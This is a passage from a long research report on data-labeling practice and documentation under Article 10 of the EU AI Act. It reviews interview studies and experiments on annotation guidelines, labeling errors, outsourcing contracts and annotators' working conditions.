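A later study, *AI Act high-risk AI compliance challenge and industry impact* (Wagner, Song and colleagues, 2025), covered six companies and three independent experts, 16 people in all. Compliance seemed harder or easier depending on a company's size, its values and brand, its experience with AI and the regulation it was already under. Existing regulation may also explain some of the Amsterdam results, in which people in banking and finance knew the rules better than people in less regulated industries.

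In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten experts, mainly in Germany, and then surveyed 15 professionals in early 2026 about turning the Act's obligations into testable requirements. Seven of the 15 named insufficient annotation or label quality as a barrier to using their data, seven named poor coverage of subgroups, and nine named cost and effort. With so few respondents, the 95% Wilson interval for the label figure runs from about 25% to 70%, and most respondents already had an interest in the subject. The survey therefore shows that some practitioners recognise the problem, but it is weak evidence of how many do.

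Only one of the 15 respondents said their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements for the Act and was monitoring them. The most common ways of handling compliance were manual reviews with checklists, tables or wikis and the controlled use of AI, each reported by 40%. Nobody collected evidence automatically, so some practitioners were still assembling records by hand after the Amsterdam interviews had ended.

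Other recent interviews have a narrower purpose. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) tested a set of process guidelines on eleven experts in October and November 2025. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from a sample designed to include organisations that provide data or annotation services. The Amsterdam sample has no such organisations.

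### How much can such interviews show?

Fourteen interviews will probably bring up most widespread problems, but they give only a rough idea of how common each one is. If 20% of practitioners have a problem and would mention it if asked, the chance that at least one of 14 randomly chosen people mentions it is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. For a problem that affects 5%, the chance is about 51%. If exactly one of the 14 mentions a problem, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of practitioners who have it runs from about 1% to 31%. The Amsterdam paper also mostly uses "many" or "several" instead of numbers, so readers can't count the answers even within the sample.

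The calculation assumes random selection, and none of these studies selected people at random. This matters most for labeling, because a sample without annotators will probably miss the problems that only annotators notice, however many people the researchers interview. An annotator might know, for instance, that the labeling guideline contradicts itself and that everyone ignores it, while a data scientist who receives the finished labels has no obvious way to find out.

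All the participants described their own work, and the Amsterdam researchers had no access to internal systems to check their accounts. People usually want to appear competent and law-abiding, so admissions of weakness are probably more reliable than claims of good practice. R3, for example, had little to gain from saying that the team couldn't document every step. Complaints about other departments deserve more caution. The four compliance specialists in the sample worked in audit, so nobody in the study could give the legal department's account of what R6 described.

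The Amsterdam interviews also can't show that any of the participants' companies would break the law, because the relevant duties did not yet apply. At the time, companies expected the first high-risk duties to apply in August 2026, between 8 and 16 months later. Participants were much less consistently aware of the AI Act than of the GDPR, which was a routine part of many people's work. Since then, some of their companies may have started proper records, and others may have put the work off when lawmakers moved the date to December 2027.

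The findings on documentation and responsibility are still fairly credible, because separate research teams heard similar complaints from people in different countries and jobs. Establishing how well companies can account for their labels would take a different kind of study. For example, a researcher could pick 50 labels from a finished dataset and ask the company to show who attached each one, under which version of the guideline, and whether anyone changed it later.

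## How do companies label data, and what goes wrong?

Companies typically give annotators written instructions, check a sample of the results and revise the instructions when problems appear. People who do this work for driver-assistance software often trace bad labels to unclear, incomplete or outdated instructions. The most detailed evidence comes from one set of car-industry interviews, although Article 10 does not apply directly to cars. People interviewed in medicine, law and education describe many of the same problems.

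### What earlier studies found

Many of the complaints are older than the AI Act. For a 2020 study, Fredriksson and colleagues interviewed data scientists at two companies and found no systematic approach to labeling, unclear responsibility for it, and difficulty predicting what a dataset would later be used for. The last problem will matter more under Article 10, because its data requirements depend on the system's intended purpose.

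In 2021, Muller and colleagues described how teams of domain experts create ground truth. Some teams designed their labels in advance from principles, some revised them in rounds, and some improvised. Improvised labels are probably the hardest to document afterwards. Also in 2021, Sambasivan and colleagues reported on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. Of these practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with data causes trouble much later. Many also said that employers valued work on models more than work on data.

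### Two papers from one set of interviews

The main sources on labeling for cars are two 2025 papers by Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues. *RE for AI in Practice* covers labeling guidelines, and *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* covers labeling errors. Both concern perception software, which uses cameras, radar and laser scanners to recognise what is around a car.

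The papers almost certainly use the same interviews. Each reports 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research institutes, and their participant tables list the same roles, employers and years of experience. Only the interview dates differ slightly (September 2024 to February 2025 in one, October 2024 to April 2025 in the other). The two papers should therefore count as one body of evidence, because a complaint that appears in both may come from a single person.

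The number of people interviewed is uncertain. The tables list 19 identification numbers, and the total reaches 20 only if a quality expert who gave two interviews is counted twice.

The companies cover most of the supply chain: a carmaker, three suppliers that sell systems directly to carmakers, and two that supply those suppliers. Three interviewees worked for a company that specialises in labeling. Most interviews lasted about two hours, so the accounts are detailed. But no interviewee's listed job was to attach labels, so the papers' descriptions of what annotators find confusing come mostly from managers, engineers and researchers.

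One author of the guideline paper also works for Volvo Cars, and one author of the error paper works for Kognic, an annotation company. An annotation company has a commercial reason to blame errors on a client's instructions rather than on its own annotators. Nothing in the error paper suggests that this incentive distorted the results, and carmaker staff also complained about instructions, but it is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

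### How companies write and change guidelines

Safety specialists and perception engineers usually decide what annotators should label. They turn legal requirements or a client's goals into a labeling guideline, often using technical standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the safety of vehicle electronics. The team then tries out the guideline, collects annotators' questions and revises it.

Clients often supply their own guidelines. A perception expert at the labeling company said it frequently revised these to make the work more efficient, and objected to annotators having to read 140 pages. The company's tool developers, annotators and product owners met before settling the rules.

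Saeeda and colleagues describe the industry's guidelines as traceable and version-controlled, but several of their interviewees described a less orderly process. A researcher at one supplier called it mostly ad hoc. The head of research at another said the team couldn't trace "which annotation version caused which issue". The paper's description may reflect what companies intend to do, or what the best of them do.

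Suppose a team labels 30,000 street images in three batches of 10,000. The first version of its guideline doesn't mention people on electric scooters, the second counts them as pedestrians, and the third gives them their own class. If the team recorded which version applied to each batch, it knows to recheck only the first 20,000 images. If it didn't, it must recheck all 30,000 or train a model on images that label scooter riders inconsistently.

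Changing a rule can therefore create a lot of rework. The perception expert described adding a new property to the labels and sending finished batches back for correction. According to the interviews, annotators often have to adapt without updated documents or proper training. The labeling software may not support the new rule. At one supplier, conflicts between versions destroyed 15% of the labels on its 3D laser data.

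Instructions can also change on the way to the annotators. A university researcher said that carmakers may not share their requirements directly with the labeling supplier, so the rules are incomplete or altered by the time they arrive. Labeling in-house avoids some of these hand-offs, but a machine-learning expert at the carmaker said that in-house teams may explain the rules in meetings and never write them down. Annex IV requires a description of labeling procedures for high-risk systems, which such a team might be unable to provide even if its labels are good.

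### Five problems with guidelines

Saeeda and colleagues group the difficulties into five challenges: edge cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources. They rate edge cases, ambiguity and limited resources as the most serious.

Edge cases, which are rare or ambiguous situations that a standard guideline doesn't handle well, came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. For example, an annotator may have to decide whether a construction worker standing in the road counts as a pedestrian. A data scientist at a supplier pointed out that a guideline can't be concise and also cover every detail. If a company adds a rule for each exception, the guideline can grow to 140 pages, and annotators may not remember the rule they need.

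Ambiguity can come from a guideline's wording or from the image. If annotators must mark only the visible parts of an object, one may draw a box around a cyclist's head and shoulders, while another may include the legs faintly visible through a fence. The team can fix that with a clearer rule, but even a clear rule won't help annotators tell whether a dark shape at the edge of a night-time photograph is a person. A quality expert with 18 years of experience thought unambiguous requirements were impossible for this reason. An "unclear" option would at least stop annotators from guessing.

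Requirements change because of new laws, technology, client wishes and edge cases. Companies usually react to these changes instead of planning for them, which causes much of the rework described above.

Labels become inconsistent when teams or suppliers apply different rules or interpret the same rule differently. A quality expert at the labeling company said that supervisors sometimes changed an annotator's label because they read the instructions differently. Unless the supervisors also change the guideline, the annotator will probably give the next similar object the original label.

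Limited resources make the other four problems worse. Labeling is poorly paid, so companies struggle to attract experts and often have to train new people. Some teams could label only 20% of the data they had collected. Annotators under time pressure skipped edge cases to meet their quotas, and one company reduced its manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%.

That cut makes labeling errors on rare objects easier to miss. Suppose a batch contains 100 partly hidden pedestrians and 20 of them have wrong labels. A 10% check would cover about 10 of the 100, and the chance of finding no errors would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A 5% check would cover about five, and the chance that the company finds no errors and concludes these labels are fine would rise to 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

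The data scientist estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labeling the data properly. Suppose that proper labeling costs €1 per image, a cheaper service costs €0.70, and each repair costs €3. The saving disappears once 10% of the images need repair, because 0.70 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.00. If 4% need repair, the cheaper service still costs less, at €0.82 per image.

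This estimate comes from one person, no published accounts support it, and the figure probably varies a lot between projects. It also covers only errors that somebody finds. A research engineer with one year of experience said their team saved days on labeling but then lost months working on a faulty model, which is a different kind of loss and could be much larger.

### Eighteen types of error

In their paper on errors, Saeeda and colleagues sorted problems into those of completeness (is anything missing?), accuracy (is the label right?) and consistency (would another annotator or tool give the same label?).

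| Dimension | Error type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attribute omission | A label lacks a detail, such as whether the car is partly hidden |
| Completeness | Missing feedback loop | Annotators repeat a mistake because nobody tells them about it |
| Completeness | Privacy and compliance omission | The team fails to anonymise people, or leaves out sensitive images because the rules are unclear |
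| Completeness | Edge-case omission | Rare situations have no labels |
| Completeness | Selection bias | Most images show clear weather in daytime |
| Completeness | Synchronisation and calibration issues | Sensors record at different times or point in slightly wrong directions |
| Accuracy | Wrong class label | An annotator calls a van a truck |
| Accuracy | Bounding-box errors | The rectangle around an object has the wrong size or position |
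| Accuracy | Granularity mismatch | Labels are more or less detailed than the project needs |
| Accuracy | Insufficient guidance | The guideline doesn't explain what to do in poor visibility |
| Accuracy | Bias-driven errors | Annotators consistently mislabel one group of objects, or trust a tool's wrong suggestions |
| Consistency | Inter-annotator disagreement | Two people give the same object different labels |
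| Consistency | Ambiguous instructions | Annotators understand the same rule differently |
| Consistency | Lack of purpose knowledge | Annotators don't know what the model is for |
| Consistency | Misaligned hand-offs | Instructions change or disappear between teams |
| Consistency | Limited review and logging | The company makes too few checks or doesn't record them |
| Consistency | Lack of frameworks and standards | Every company follows its own rules |
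| Consistency | Cross-modality misalignment | Camera and laser labels put one object in two places |

Only about six of these are label errors in the strict sense: omitted attributes, omitted edge cases, wrong classes, bad bounding boxes, the wrong level of detail and errors caused by bias. Most of the others are causes of label errors or faults in the underlying data. A van labeled as a truck because of a vague guideline would fit at least two rows, so a company using the list to count errors would need a rule against double counting.

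The researchers also chose problems for the list by how common they were rather than how dangerous. They began with 64 types and removed those that came up three times or fewer, which left 18. An error that only one interviewee had seen would not be on the list even if it had caused a crash, although the paper discusses some of the rarer problems separately.

Among accuracy problems, practitioners mentioned insufficient guidance most often; among consistency problems, ambiguous instructions; and among completeness problems, the missing feedback loop and selection bias. The answers about guidance and instructions are more credible because managers and engineers had little reason to blame instructions that they or their colleagues had written. But the guideline paper draws on the same conversations, so the researchers presumably asked a lot about guidelines, which partly explains why these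 problems came up so often.

### How an error reaches the model

One supplier used a list of classes from the United States that did not include trams. In a European city, annotators with that list would have to label a tram as a bus or leave it unlabeled. If they did both, the model would learn that a tram is sometimes a bus and sometimes part of the background. It might then fail to detect a tram, or predict that it will pull over like a bus. More careful annotators wouldn't help, because the list has no correct label for a tram. In a high-risk system, this would be a problem under Article 10(2)(a), on design choices, and Article 10(4), on the geographical setting.

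Errors can also begin before labeling. A researcher at a research institute explained that unless a project synchronises its sensors, the same object appears in different places in their data. If the laser scanner records 0.1 seconds after the camera, a car crossing the road at 72 km/h will have moved 2 metres in between. Even if an annotator draws a perfect box on the camera image, the box will be 2 metres from the car when the software transfers it to the laser data. A model trained on both would get contradictory information about where cars are. The team could easily catch this by comparing timestamps, but interviewees reported that such checks were missing.

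An expert who tests systems for the carmaker warned against "optimistic annotations", boxes that are too small for the object and can cause trouble in collision avoidance. If a hedge hides the last metre of a truck and annotators mark only what they can see, the model may learn to underestimate the length of trucks. The car would then act as if it had a metre more space than it does.

These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from practitioners' accounts. Saeeda and colleagues did not test the effects by training models with and without each type of error, and they call for studies that measure the effect on performance. Until those studies are done, companies can use the taxonomy to look for errors but not to decide which to fix first.

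### What practitioners thought of the taxonomy

Four experts assessed the list in a structured questionnaire: a safety expert at a carmaker, a machine-learning engineer at a direct supplier, and a customer-services director and a perception expert from further down the supply chain. All four found it useful. The safety expert compared it to the catalogues of possible failures that engineers use to analyse mechanical parts, and the engineer called it a "cheat sheet" for reviewing a labeling process. The other two would use it to train new staff and to discuss quality with clients.

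They also suggested merging overlapping categories and separating errors made by people from those caused by automation or tools. One proposed adding a score for how severe and how likely each error is, which would partly make up for the removal of rare errors.

Four favourable opinions are weak evidence that the taxonomy works. A better test would be to give two quality teams the same 200 faulty labels and see whether both teams sort them into the same categories. The teams might often disagree, because "insufficient guidance" and "ambiguous instructions" overlap so much.

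### Does Article 10 apply to cars?

Saeeda and colleagues recommend aligning labeling guidelines with the AI Act, which may be sensible even though Article 10 does not bind carmakers directly, because cars fall under Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2(2), as amended in July 2026, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Some rules on supervised test environments will also apply once the sectoral laws include the high-risk requirements. Articles 10, 11, 17 and 18 are not on the list, so the Act itself doesn't require a carmaker to document how it labeled pedestrians.

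The data requirements may still reach cars through vehicle law. Articles 102 to 110, which have applied since 27 July 2026, amend sectoral laws. Under these amendments, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 10, into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles. For machinery, such rules must apply by 2 August 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for cars. The Commission also has some freedom in how it takes the requirements into account, so its rules on labels could be weaker than Article 10.

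According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products to check whether it conforms with Articles 8 to 15. A carmaker that wants to take part in such road tests may therefore also have to show how it handled its training data, but only in countries that choose to set them up.

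The same kind of label can be covered by the Act when it is used in another product. Annex III includes safety components for managing road traffic, so a system that uses roadside cameras to protect pedestrians at a crossing could be high-risk. Software that a delivery company uses to evaluate its drivers from video could also be high-risk. A labeling supplier might work on images for all three products in one week, and Article 10 would apply to two of them.

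The car interviews therefore can't show whether companies comply with Article 10. They can still help predict where high-risk providers will have trouble, since a recruitment company also has to write guidelines, change them and pass them on. Other providers could have more trouble than car companies, which have long experience of safety engineering that a software start-up may lack. They could also have less, because marking a CV "suitable" is easier than labeling moving objects across several sensors.

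### How do medical teams label data?

Evidence from medical AI is more relevant to the Act's requirements. The EU's medical device laws are listed in Section A of Annex I, so Article 10 is due to apply directly to high-risk medical AI, subject to any limits the Commission sets.

*Zones of (un)certainty* (Luitse and Blanke, 2026) reports on interviews with 12 people at two Dutch university medical centres, held between March and June 2025. Seven were doctoral candidates in medical AI and five were junior doctors working on doctorates. Unlike most of the car-industry interviewees, they labeled data themselves, and the researchers asked them to think aloud while they did it.

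The main shortage was expertise. Few people can interpret images taken inside coronary arteries, so three of the AI researchers had to label theirs themselves, although they weren't doctors. One needed an hour per image at first and later about half an hour, and the team had labeled only 2% of its data. At half an hour each, 1,000 images would take 500 hours to label once and 1,000 hours to label twice. A requirement for double labeling would therefore be much harder to meet here than for the nursing applications, which take about a minute each to label.

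The teams developed their rules while they worked. One researcher, outlining knee implants on scans, realised that they didn't fully know what an implant looked like. They showed screenshots to clinicians, learned that some marked areas weren't part of the implant, and gradually wrote a protocol. Labels made before such a correction need to be rechecked. Other teams kept doubtful cases in a spreadsheet, which one team called the "holy Excel", or recorded their agreements in a standard operating procedure. Even a dated spreadsheet of difficult decisions could supply much of what a provider needs to explain its labels.

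Doubtful cases can also disappear from the data. A doctor labeling heart recordings for an irregular rhythm sometimes asked colleagues for their opinions. If all three disagreed, the doctor recorded that they could not judge the case, and the project did not use it. Excluding such cases is better than inventing labels, but it can make the finished system look more accurate than it is. Suppose later examinations reveal that a model is right about 95% of clear recordings and 60% of unclear ones. If 10% of a hospital's recordings are unclear, the model's real accuracy there is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%, but testing it only on clear recordings would give 95%. The provider should therefore report how many cases it excluded, and why.

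One intensive-care project used a stricter procedure to match 73,334 hospital variables to standard medical terms. A language model suggested matches, one doctoral researcher chose a match, and another checked it. If the researchers couldn't settle a disagreement by discussing it, they asked an intensive-care specialist at the hospital that had supplied the data. The specialist was more likely to know what the hospital had meant by a variable, which an outside labeling company might struggle to find out.

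The Dutch interviews are limited because the researchers recruited people through their professional networks and most participants were preparing data for research. The Act doesn't cover systems developed solely for scientific research, so some of these labels may never have to meet its requirements. A medical device company may have more money for specialists, or it may buy a dataset after the spreadsheet of doubtful cases has been lost.

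Medical studies often give few details about their labels. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* reviews 24 studies of software that assigns diagnosis codes to clinical texts. Only one of them (4.2%) reported several levels of quality assurance for its labels, though others may have checked their labels without saying so.

Under *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, authors should report where their labels came from, how many annotators there were and what qualifications they had. They should also report measures of agreement and how disagreements were resolved, where possible. These items are far more specific than the Act's term "labelling procedures". The checklist recommends the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", because annotators can be uncertain.

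### Are law and education any different?

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten people in November and December 2025 for *Data Annotation as Measurement*. Five had worked on legal data, three on educational data and two on general machine learning. All were researchers in North America, so the interviews are not evidence about European companies, but they labeled the kinds of text that high-risk systems for courts or schools might use.

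Even the amount of text labeled at once could change the result. One team labeled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Lawyers and witnesses interrupted each other so often that annotators couldn't agree on whether to label each sentence or the whole exchange. The team chose longer passages to improve agreement, but a stereotype repeated three times in one passage then counted only once. The participant who described the project said repetition affects how people respond to a statement, so the more consistent labels left out important information.

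Another participant was studying whether website terms were clear. Removing the web formatting would have made the text easier for annotators to read, but could have removed the bold type and font sizes that made the original clear or unclear. Published descriptions of labeling rarely mention decisions like this, although Article 10(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to consider such design choices and assumptions.

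To check quality, eight of the ten participants looked through some of the labels, seven measured agreement between annotators, and four compared labels with a set of trusted answers. Several knew that high agreement didn't prove the labels were correct, but felt they needed it to convince others. Companies may face the same pressure from clients or auditors, since a single agreement figure is easier to present than a discussion of what the labels mean.

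Harvey and colleagues also reviewed 132 publications and divided labeling problems into five groups by cause. This is more useful for choosing a remedy than the 18-part car taxonomy, which mixes causes with results. Applied to street images, it might look like this:

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator overlooks a cyclist whom the guideline says to mark | Retrain the annotator or give feedback |
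| Ambiguity | The guideline doesn't say whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian | Clarify the guideline |
| Impossibility | The image is too dark to show whether there is a person | Process the image again or remove it |
| Subjectivity | Annotators must judge whether a driver looks aggressive | Define the class more precisely |
| Identity | The project wanted human drivers' opinions, but an AI model supplied them | Exclude the unsuitable annotator |

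If a company blames annotators for every disagreement, it may replace people who were correctly following an ambiguous guideline. The new annotators would disagree just as often.

Very few participants had asked an annotator to label the same items again later, and one doubted that anyone had ever done it. It seems worthwhile, because one annotator in the Dutch interviews said they might decide differently about the same image two days later. A company could test this by mixing 100 old items into a later batch without telling the annotator. Even a team with only one available specialist could do this.

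## Who answers for labels when the work is outsourced?

The provider answers for the labels, even when it outsources the work. The nursing-software company must still meet Article 10 and describe the labeling in its own documentation if it hires an annotation company to label its applications. The annotation company answers to its client under a contract, and the annotators answer to the annotation company or to an online platform. Researchers who studied this work in Argentina, Bulgaria and Venezuela found that clients usually decide what labels mean and that annotators have good reasons not to argue.

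### What passes between client and annotator

A client sends data and a guideline, annotators send back questions and labels, and the client or a supervisor returns answers and corrections. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang observed this exchange in mid-2019 at two annotation companies, one with about 200 data workers in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia with about 60 freelancers. They also held 24 interviews, some with managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff of a Berlin firm that uses labeled images.

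At the Argentine company, a reviewer who can't answer an annotator's question asks the team leader, then a quality analyst, and finally the client. Suppose an annotator asks whether a nursing licence that expires next month is valid. The question may pass through three people before it reaches someone who can decide, and the answer has to come back the same way. If only the annotator who asked gets the answer, the others will keep guessing.

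In Sofia, the founder explained a client's English instructions for labeling damaged cars. One annotator translated them into Arabic for colleagues and answered their later questions in a chat channel. A provider that kept only its own instructions would therefore have an incomplete record of the rules annotators applied. Some annotation companies also pass parts of large projects on to other companies, where rules and records can get lost too.

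Miceli and colleagues found little documentation of annotation steps, including who had made each decision and why. A later paper, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) by Miceli and Posada, describes what is apparently the same Argentine company more favorably. The company kept a history of changes to clients' instructions, partly to protect itself if a client complained. Such a history would help a provider show which rules applied when, but not who changed a particular label.

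### Does Article 25(4) cover annotation services?

Under the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated in" the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. That paragraph of Article 25 does not mention data or annotation.

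Labeling is plainly a service, but it is unclear whether that service is used "in" the AI system. On a narrow reading it isn't, because the finished nursing software contains weights that the labels helped to set, but no labels, and it runs without annotators. Lawmakers also added only "AI model" to the list in 2026, not data. That term is missing from the older wording reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* page. But the addition may only have been a clarification, since CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report from the month before the amendment, already counted models as components.

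The broader reading seems better. The agreement exists so that the provider can comply, and a provider can't describe its labeling procedures if the only people who know them don't have to share them. Recital 88 also lists training, testing and evaluating a model among the purposes suppliers' services may serve. CERRE says the paragraph covers "input suppliers", which would naturally describe a company that supplies labels. Still, an annotation company could argue from the wording that the paragraph doesn't apply to it.

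A sensible provider would sign an agreement under either reading. If the applications contain personal data, the GDPR already requires a contract with a company that processes them on the provider's behalf. The difference matters most when the supplier refuses to sign. Article 25(4) puts the duty to agree on both parties, so under the broad reading a ten-person start-up could tell a large annotation company that the law requires it to hand over its records, while under the narrow reading the start-up would have to bargain for them.

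Some cases remain awkward even if annotation services are covered:

- A company that sells a finished, labeled dataset may be supplying a product rather than a service, and it is debatable whether a dataset is a "component".
- The paragraph exempts tools, services, processes and components that third parties make publicly available under a free and open-source licence. A provider that downloads an open dataset probably can't demand an explanation of its labels.
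- Nothing in the paragraph expressly requires an annotation company to impose the same terms on its subcontractors.
- On a crowdwork platform, the supplier could be the platform or each individual worker.

The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees parts of the Act, may publish free, voluntary model terms for these contracts. A contract can entitle the provider to compensation for bad labels, but it can't transfer the provider's duties under the Act. Labeling data doesn't make an annotation company a provider, but doing something listed in Article 25(1) would, such as putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market.

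Neither Article 10 nor Article 25 mentions annotators' pay, hours, contracts or health, so a written agreement could satisfy Article 25(4) without covering any of them.

### Who decides what a label means?

In the projects that Miceli and colleagues observed, the client answered for the labels. Staff at both companies defined quality in roughly the same way, as doing what the client expects. On an earlier project, one Argentine reviewer had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

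The clearest example comes from Sofia, where a client wanted photographs of faces labeled by sex, age band and ethnicity. Annotators had to choose among seven ethnic labels, including "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino", and decide whether a person was over 65. The annotator who managed the project said the work was easy and nobody had asked any questions about it. He demonstrated the task by zooming in on the skin around someone's eyes.

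Labels for age or Korean origin record how old or how Korean a person looks to an annotator, rather than the person's actual age or origin. For a high-risk system, Article 10(2)(d) would require the provider to state its assumption that appearance indicates age or origin. The provider shouldn't expect annotators to point out the problem.

Annotators didn't necessarily want more freedom. A potential client asked the Argentine company to invent its own categories for vehicles at a gas station. The team had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own class. One reviewer said they weren't used to such ambiguity, and the quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. It makes sense for the provider to settle these questions, because it knows the intended purpose and is responsible for the result. But this becomes a problem when annotators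 know something the provider doesn't and have no practical way to say so.

The main finding is less certain because many annotators in Sofia spoke limited English, and the researchers report that some oversimplified their answers. An annotator who says "everything is clear" in a third language may have doubts they struggle to express. Both companies also specialised in hiring people from disadvantaged groups, and their workers may have been unusually reluctant to criticise a client.

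### Why annotators follow instructions they doubt

Miceli and Posada studied people who were even less able to object. Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, 41 of them with data workers at the Argentine company and on three platforms operating in Venezuela. The study reuses Argentine fieldwork and some interviewees from the earlier one, so the main new evidence comes from Venezuela.

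Platform instructions often contained threats, such as that people who gave low-quality responses would "be banned and not paid". Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, when the minimum wage they reported was about $1 a month, so a ban could cost them most of their income. They could withdraw money only after earning a minimum of between $5 and $12, and workers banned before reaching it lost what they had earned. The workers also had no way to send feedback to clients.

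These rules reward annotators for predicting the client's answer. Suppose an annotator who used to be a nurse is 90% sure that an applicant's care-home experience makes the applicant suitable, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the client will reject that label. To protect her pay, she should choose "unsuitable". If her colleagues reason the same way, the labels will agree and the provider will never learn that several experienced people thought its rule was wrong. One worker described a similar conflict over hate speech, saying that the client wouldn't count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently.

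Language made this worse, because two of the platforms gave instructions only in English and the third used faulty automatic translations. Workers therefore wrote Spanish guides for one another, with translated definitions, examples and advice on avoiding bans. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a four-country study, also found that online groups helped Venezuelan workers understand what clients wanted. A worker-written guide can prevent many errors, but a mistake in it will spread to everyone who uses it, and the provider may not know the guide exists.

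It is unclear how common these guides are, because Miceli and Posada recruited platform workers through online groups, so everyone they interviewed had some connection to such a group. Workers' dependence on clients is better established. In the four-country study, platform work was the main source of income for three quarters of the Venezuelan workers. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), which compares Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, describes a "regulatory vacuum" in which foreign platforms can set and enforce their own rules.

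### Do clients care who the annotators are?

Two thirds of the Venezuelan workers in the four-country study were men, and 70% were under 35. A provider that uses a platform with a workforce like this gets most of its labels from men, and most from people under 35, without having chosen to. This probably doesn't matter when workers outline a surgical instrument, but it could when they judge whether a job applicant sounds "confident".

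Kapania, Taylor and Wang interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44 for *A hunt for the Snark*. Practitioners had thoughtful views on annotator diversity but rarely planned for it when they had data labeled, partly because they could see little of how annotators were hired. The Act doesn't require a diverse group of annotators. But if a provider suspects that older and younger annotators judge applicants differently, it can't check this under Article 10(2)(f) without knowing at least roughly who labeled what, and the annotation company may be the only one with that information.

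Recent research has moved towards treating disagreement among labelers as useful. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed work published between 2020 and 2025 at seven leading conferences and argue that assuming a single ground truth wrongly reduces human disagreement to technical noise. That is persuasive for judgments such as "confident", but much less so when a labeler has overlooked a licence date. In the newest interviews, which Harvey and colleagues conducted in late 2025, all ten participants had labeled data, but nine had also managed annotation, so they had more say over the rules than a platform worker does.

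### Do better instructions lead to better labels?

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested this in an experiment, which is rare in this field. They first surveyed annotators at five annotation companies and kept 298 reliable responses. The annotators named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of trouble concentrating (50%) and poor input data (45%).

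In the experiment, 156 annotators from four companies and 708 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, outlined surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. Each person saw one of three versions of the instructions. The four companies and Mechanical Turk each labeled the same 234 images four times with each version, for a total of 14,040 annotated images. An error counted as severe if the outline didn't overlap the correct one at all, for example because the annotator had missed an instrument.

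| Instructions | Length | Severe errors (median change across the five suppliers) |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 7 slides, 168 words | Baseline |
| Longer text, with rare cases and counterexamples | 10 slides, 446 words | +0.4% compared with short text |
| Longer text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | −33.9% compared with longer text |

Longer text alone made no statistically significant difference, although annotators had expected it to help. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five suppliers, by between 13.6% and 52.3%. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times the odds with the short text (95% interval 0.28 to 0.50). If 40% of images had a severe error with the short text, about 20% would have one with pictures. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as dark ones or those with crossing instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, pictures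 didn't help them outline it significantly better.

The version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the longer text, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of pictures. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers didn't answer questions about the instructions. In a normal project an annotator might ask about a confusing case, so the written instructions would matter less. The lead author had worked for understand.ai, which sponsored the annotations. An annotation company benefits from the conclusion that clients should write better instructions, but the result is large and consistent enough to make this a minor concern.

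In *Quality Assured* (2024), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues went on to study whether annotation companies' own checks improve labels. They analysed 57,648 images labelled by 924 annotators. At the four companies, 34 reviewers could correct every image before delivery. With the two longer versions of the instructions, review left the median quality score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions helped far more. Review was more useful for certain difficult images, such as those with dark or partly hidden objects.

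Both papers used the same dataset and instructions, and the second probably reuses many of the first one's annotations, so it is not an independent replication. Nobody has shown that the result holds for text, where it would be hard to draw a picture of, say, a "suitable" CV. Worked examples might serve the same purpose, but that is a guess.

A provider that relies on a supplier's promise to check every label normally receives only the reviewed labels, so it can't tell how many mistakes the reviewers corrected, if any. The provider could ask for the labels from both before and after review, which would also improve traceability.

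### Are working conditions a data-quality matter?

Miceli and Posada argue that better conditions and more say for data workers would help produce high-quality data. One could apply this to Article 10, which requires labels to be as free of errors as possible and labeling practices to suit the system's purpose. One could argue that low piece rates, threats and the lack of any way to ask questions make annotators rush or hide their doubts, and that the provider can change these conditions by choosing a different supplier or contract. A provider that leaves them in place would therefore not have done everything possible to avoid errors.

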